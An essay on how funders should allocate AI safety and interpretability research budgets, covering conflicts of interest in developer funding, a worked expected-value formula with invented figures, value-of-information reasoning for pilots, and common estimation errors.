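Funding, model access and regulation work best together. A foundation could pay the salaries of an outside team, a developer could give the team computing power and access to its models, and a government could require the developer to publish a response to the findings. Each would contribute what it can most easily provide, and the team would not depend on the developer for its wages.

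### When a developer funds the study of its own models

A developer that pays for research on its own models has a stake in the findings. It can influence them without falsifying anything, by choosing questions unlikely to hurt it, selecting agreeable researchers, or ending access when the results become uncomfortable.

How much the source of funding matters depends on the purpose of the research. A developer debugging its training benefits from accurate findings, so there is little harm in its paying Goodfire or its own staff to find faults. When the research is meant to assure the public or a regulator that a model is safe, the developer benefits from a favorable result whether or not it is true. Independent funding is therefore most useful for assessments that outsiders will rely on, and a foundation with a small budget should usually leave debugging to the companies.

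Refusing payment from a developer removes only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it needs OpenAI's agreement for the larger assessment, with deeper access, that it hopes to do in early 2027. An organisation in that position might soften a report without anyone asking it to. A developer could reduce the pressure by committing to the second assessment before it sees the results of the first.

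Pooling money is another partial remedy. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the UK's Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic also backs it. According to Particle's *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, OpenAI said its contribution would not influence which projects were chosen. However, the fund's published rules allow each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. As a simple safeguard, developers could give money without scoring proposals, or at least withdraw from decisions about research on their own models.

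Investments create less obvious conflicts. Anthropic has a stake in Goodfire, whose researchers will now study the internals of models made by Anthropic's main competitor. Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, funds academic work that may support or undermine Goodfire's claims, and Schmidt has also invested in Goodfire. Neither fact shows that anyone has acted improperly, but a panel that compares Goodfire's methods with others should know about both and shouldn't rely on Goodfire's backers to choose the test.

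Excluding all developer funding would be a mistake, since developers control the models and can pay for work few others could afford. A public funder gets more independence from the same budget by paying for the steps where a developer's interest does the most damage: choosing the question, repeating the key experiments and deciding what to publish.

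## Combining the criteria in one budget

Rankings by capability, deployment risk and incidents can disagree, and none of them takes account of cost. A manager who has to fit everything into one budget can compare projects by estimating, for each,

value per researcher-year = L × p × r / c

L is the expected loss if nobody does the project, calculated the same way as a deployment's expected harm. The project has probability p of succeeding, success would remove a share r of the loss, and the work takes c researcher-years.

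A model's capability and its uses mainly affect L. An incident can also raise p, because researchers start with a known fault and a record of it. The three criteria provide little information about r or c, so a project can rank first on all three and still be a poor use of researchers.

### An example with 35 researcher-years

All the numbers in this example are invented. Losses are in arbitrary units.

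| Project | L | p | r | c | Loss removed (L × p × r) | Value per researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root-cause study of an incident | 20 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Audit of a widely used model | 40 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Monitor for the most capable internal model | 100 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Basic science for later models | 200 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 |

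The first three projects use the whole budget and remove 13 units of loss. A manager who ranked by capability alone would spend all 35 years on the monitor. If each year after the first 20 removes half as much loss, this would remove 6 + 15 × 0.15 = 8.25 units.

Choosing projects from the top of the table works here because the first three together take exactly 35 researcher-years. With only 30 researcher-years and no way to split projects, the best choice would be the audit and the monitor, which together remove 10 units. The incident study would be left out even though it has the highest value per researcher-year.

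### The number that decides the result

Basic science narrowly misses out, but its p of 0.05 is little more than a guess because the case for it relies on rare discoveries. If p were 0.10, basic science would remove 8 units and replace the monitor, raising the total to 15. The two projects tie at p = 0.075, because 200 × 0.075 × 0.4 = 6. Reasonable people could put p above or below 0.075, so the use of 20 of the 35 years depends on the least certain number in the table.

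Most of the other estimates matter less. Halving the chance of success for the audit or the incident study would leave the same three projects in the budget, so the manager should spend little time refining those figures and much more comparing the monitor with basic science.

The same uncertainty affects much larger decisions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models proposals for slowing AI development that would limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the length of the delay. In a scenario built on the AI Futures Project's judgements, development may last no more than 30 months, and safety research has to reduce the final model's risk by a factor of about 57. This would take at least 17.2 months even if a laboratory used all its computing power for safety. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms. If it were half as productive as the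 scenario assumes, the same reduction would take over 34 months, and no policy could respect both limits.

Uncertainty about a number doesn't always matter this much. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), finds that a regulator could reserve a constant share of computing power for safety research before knowing how well the research works, and lose little by doing so. This holds for the rules Gan tested, provided the safety work doesn't also advance capability. A manager should therefore check whether reducing an uncertainty could change the budget before funding work to reduce it.

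### What a pilot is worth

Health economists use value-of-information analysis to make that check. It compares the result of deciding now with the expected result of deciding after learning more. For a cancer screening programme, Minelli and Baio (2015) explain in *Value of Information*, the analysis might show that the test's sensitivity is most worth studying. They also point out that ranking diseases by the harm they cause can identify neglected areas but not which research to do within them. Ranking AI models by deployment risk has the same limitation.

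In the invented budget, suppose that p for basic science is equally likely to be 0.10 or zero, which averages to the 0.05 in the table. A pilot that showed which value was correct would lead the manager to switch projects half the time, for a gain of 2 units, so it is worth 1 unit on average. A pilot lasting one researcher-year would be worthwhile, because it would displace work worth 0.3 to 0.4 units. One lasting three researcher-years would displace slightly more value than it could add.

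Real pilots can also give the wrong answer. If this one were right 80% of the time, a good result would raise the estimate of p only to 0.08. Basic science would then remove 6.4 units, compared with the monitor's 6. Since a good result comes up half the time, the average gain is 0.2 units, which is less than the pilot costs. The gain rises to 0.6 units at 90% accuracy and is zero at 75% or below, because even a good result wouldn't justify switching. A funder should therefore ask applicants how often their pilot would be wrong, as well as what it would cost.

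Information is worth more when more money depends on it. The charity evaluator GiveWell made 18 grants in 2025, totalling about $39 million, to improve its later funding decisions (*Podcast Episode 26*, 2026). Brown's *How does research affect philanthropy?* gives an example in which a $2 million study has a 30% chance of redirecting $10 million a year for ten years, from a programme 10 times as cost-effective as giving people cash to one 11 times as cost-effective. Before discounting, the expected gain is worth 0.3 × $100 million × 1, or $30 million in cash transfers. Spending the $2 million on the existing programme instead would do as much good as $20 million in cash transfers. The study is therefore worth funding, but it wouldn't be if it could redirect only $5 million a year.

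*Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025) reports that some studies GiveWell funded later affected tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars in grants. A foundation that publishes the results of an interpretability pilot could likewise influence other funders. If ten funders faced the same choice as the manager in the example and acted on the result, a perfect pilot would be worth 10 units instead of 1. These shared benefits are a good reason for foundations and governments to pay for pilots.

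What a pilot measures can matter more than its size. *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)* estimates the value of a further trial with 1,267 participants. Data on clinical outcomes alone would be worth about £249 per patient, and adding data on costs and quality of life would raise this to £3,097. Cutting the trial to 840 participants would save about £500,000 and leave its net value almost unchanged. For the monitor, the most useful measurement is probably how often it catches misbehaviour that a text-based monitor misses, because accuracy alone wouldn't show whether anyone needs it.

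A pilot can also be a study that informs the funding decision, rather than a small version of the project. GiveWell paid for a household survey in six Indian cities to find out how much iron-fortified flour people were eating, then used the answer in deciding to renew a grant. An equivalent for basic science would be to test whether an existing explanation of a small model predicts anything about a larger one. *AI Strategy* (2026), which is about choosing AI products, recommends committing to expensive and risky projects in stages. The manager could commit two researcher-years to basic science and decide on the other 18 after seeing the results.

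### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives each project a single rate of return, but returns usually fall as effort grows. Halving the rate once a project exceeds its planned effort is only a rough correction. Under that rule, spending all 35 years on the incident study would remove 12 units, which would be possible only if a successful study eliminated the entire loss of 20.

For a whole research area, there is a better approximation. Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, argues that the benefits of a field with many different problems tend to grow with the logarithm of the resources R that go into it:

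B = k log R + constant

If ten problems take a month each, ten take ten months each and ten take a hundred months each, the three groups take 10, 100 and 1,000 months in total. When hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones, each group brings the same benefit, so total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent. If that benefit is k ln(R), where R is the resources spent in an area and k is a constant for that area, the next unit of resources adds about k/R. The next researcher is therefore worth about ten times as much in an area with 10 researchers as in one with 100 and the same k.

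R includes everyone's resources, not only the funder's. The approximation breaks down near the beginning and end of a field, and where one discovery is worth far more than all the rest. Interpretability is a young field, and some researchers expect such a discovery, so the rule suits its routine work better than its basic science.

Projects can also affect one another. Suppose that a successful incident study would raise the monitor's p from 0.2 to 0.3 by showing researchers what to look for. The monitor would then remove 9 units instead of 6. The study succeeds 60% of the time, so this adds an expected 1.8 units to its value, which rises from 0.60 to 0.96 per researcher-year. The study should also come before the monitor. Other projects overlap, so their combined value is less than the sum of their separate values. If the monitor and the study would each independently remove half of the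 same loss, together they would remove three-quarters of it.

In Gan's model, safety knowledge gained early is worth more because it protects more of what follows. If an AI model will be in use for 24 months at a steady level of risk, a monitor that takes six months to build can affect three-quarters of the loss, while one that takes 18 months can affect only a quarter.

The estimates also depend on who does the work. A laboratory might build the monitor in 20 researcher-years, but for an outside group that can't get access to the model, p is zero.

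Finally, someone else might do the project anyway. GiveWell (2023) lists this among the questions that affect a programme's value but that studies can't easily answer. If there is a 70% chance that a laboratory would build the monitor without the grant, the grant's value falls from 0.30 to 0.09 per researcher-year, and basic science becomes the better choice. This calculation reduces the value too much if the grant would free the laboratory's staff for other useful safety work.

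Often the other funder would do the same work, but later. Good Ventures' *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* values a trial of a tuberculosis treatment by assuming the grant would lead to the treatment's adoption one year sooner. By the same method, a foundation that funds a monitor two years before a laboratory would have built one should take credit only for the losses the monitor prevents in those two years.

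### Checking and revising the budget

Even if the estimates are right on average, the top-ranked project will probably fall short of its estimate, because choosing the highest estimate tends to select an overestimate (Smith and Winkler, 2006, *The Optimizer's Curse*). In their illustration, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal points out that the effect also favours the most uncertain options.

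A manager can correct for this by moving each estimate towards the typical value of similar projects, and moving the least certain ones furthest:

corrected value = m + w × (estimate − m), where w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here m is the typical value, s is how much projects' true values vary around it, and e is the likely error in the estimate. With m = 0.30 and s = 0.10, the incident study's estimate of 0.60 falls to 0.36 if its likely error is 0.20. The audit's estimate of 0.40 falls only to 0.38 if its likely error is 0.05, so the audit now ranks first.

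A project can also look successful because its team has learned to score well on the chosen task. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of Google DeepMind's approach, warns that the more a team optimises a proxy task, the more likely the task is to drift from the real goal.

| Common error | Sign of it |
|---|---|
| Taking the top estimate at face value | The winning project is also the one with the least evidence |
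| Treating importance as marginal value | The proposal describes the danger at length but not what another researcher would add |
| Counting a loss twice | The projects together would remove more than the total loss |
| Ignoring other funders | Nobody has asked the laboratories what they are already doing |
| Running a pilot that can't affect the decision | Nobody can name a result that would cancel the project |
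| Optimising the proxy task | Scores rise, but developers make no different decisions about training, monitoring or release |
| Counting only the funder's own losses | Harm to the public hardly changes L |
| Continuing because of past spending | The argument for the project is how much it has already cost |

A funder has to record its estimates to find out whether they are accurate. Anthropic states its confidence in meeting goals on its Frontier Safety Roadmap and archives old versions. In February 2026, it was moderately confident that it could build its automated attacker by 1 January 2027, and it finished in October. A funder that records p for every project can check, after a few dozen projects, whether those it gave a 20% chance succeeded about a fifth of the time.

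A review every six months is probably frequent enough for most budgets, but some events justify an earlier one:

- New evidence moves an estimate past the point where the choice changes. In the example, this happens if p for basic science rises above 0.075 or p for the monitor falls below about 0.13.
- Another funder enters or leaves the area.
- A developer replaces the model under study or gives it new permissions.
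- An incident occurs that nobody can explain.
- An existing safeguard becomes less reliable, as monitoring of written reasoning has.

A review should compare only the work remaining on a project with the benefit still to come from it. If the monitor is half finished and its p is still 0.2, another 10 researcher-years will remove 6 units, or 0.60 per researcher-year, which is twice its original value. The manager should finish it even if a new project looks better than the monitor did at the start. But if the first 10 researcher-years have reduced p to 0.05, finishing would be worth only 0.15 per researcher-year, and the researchers should move to something else.
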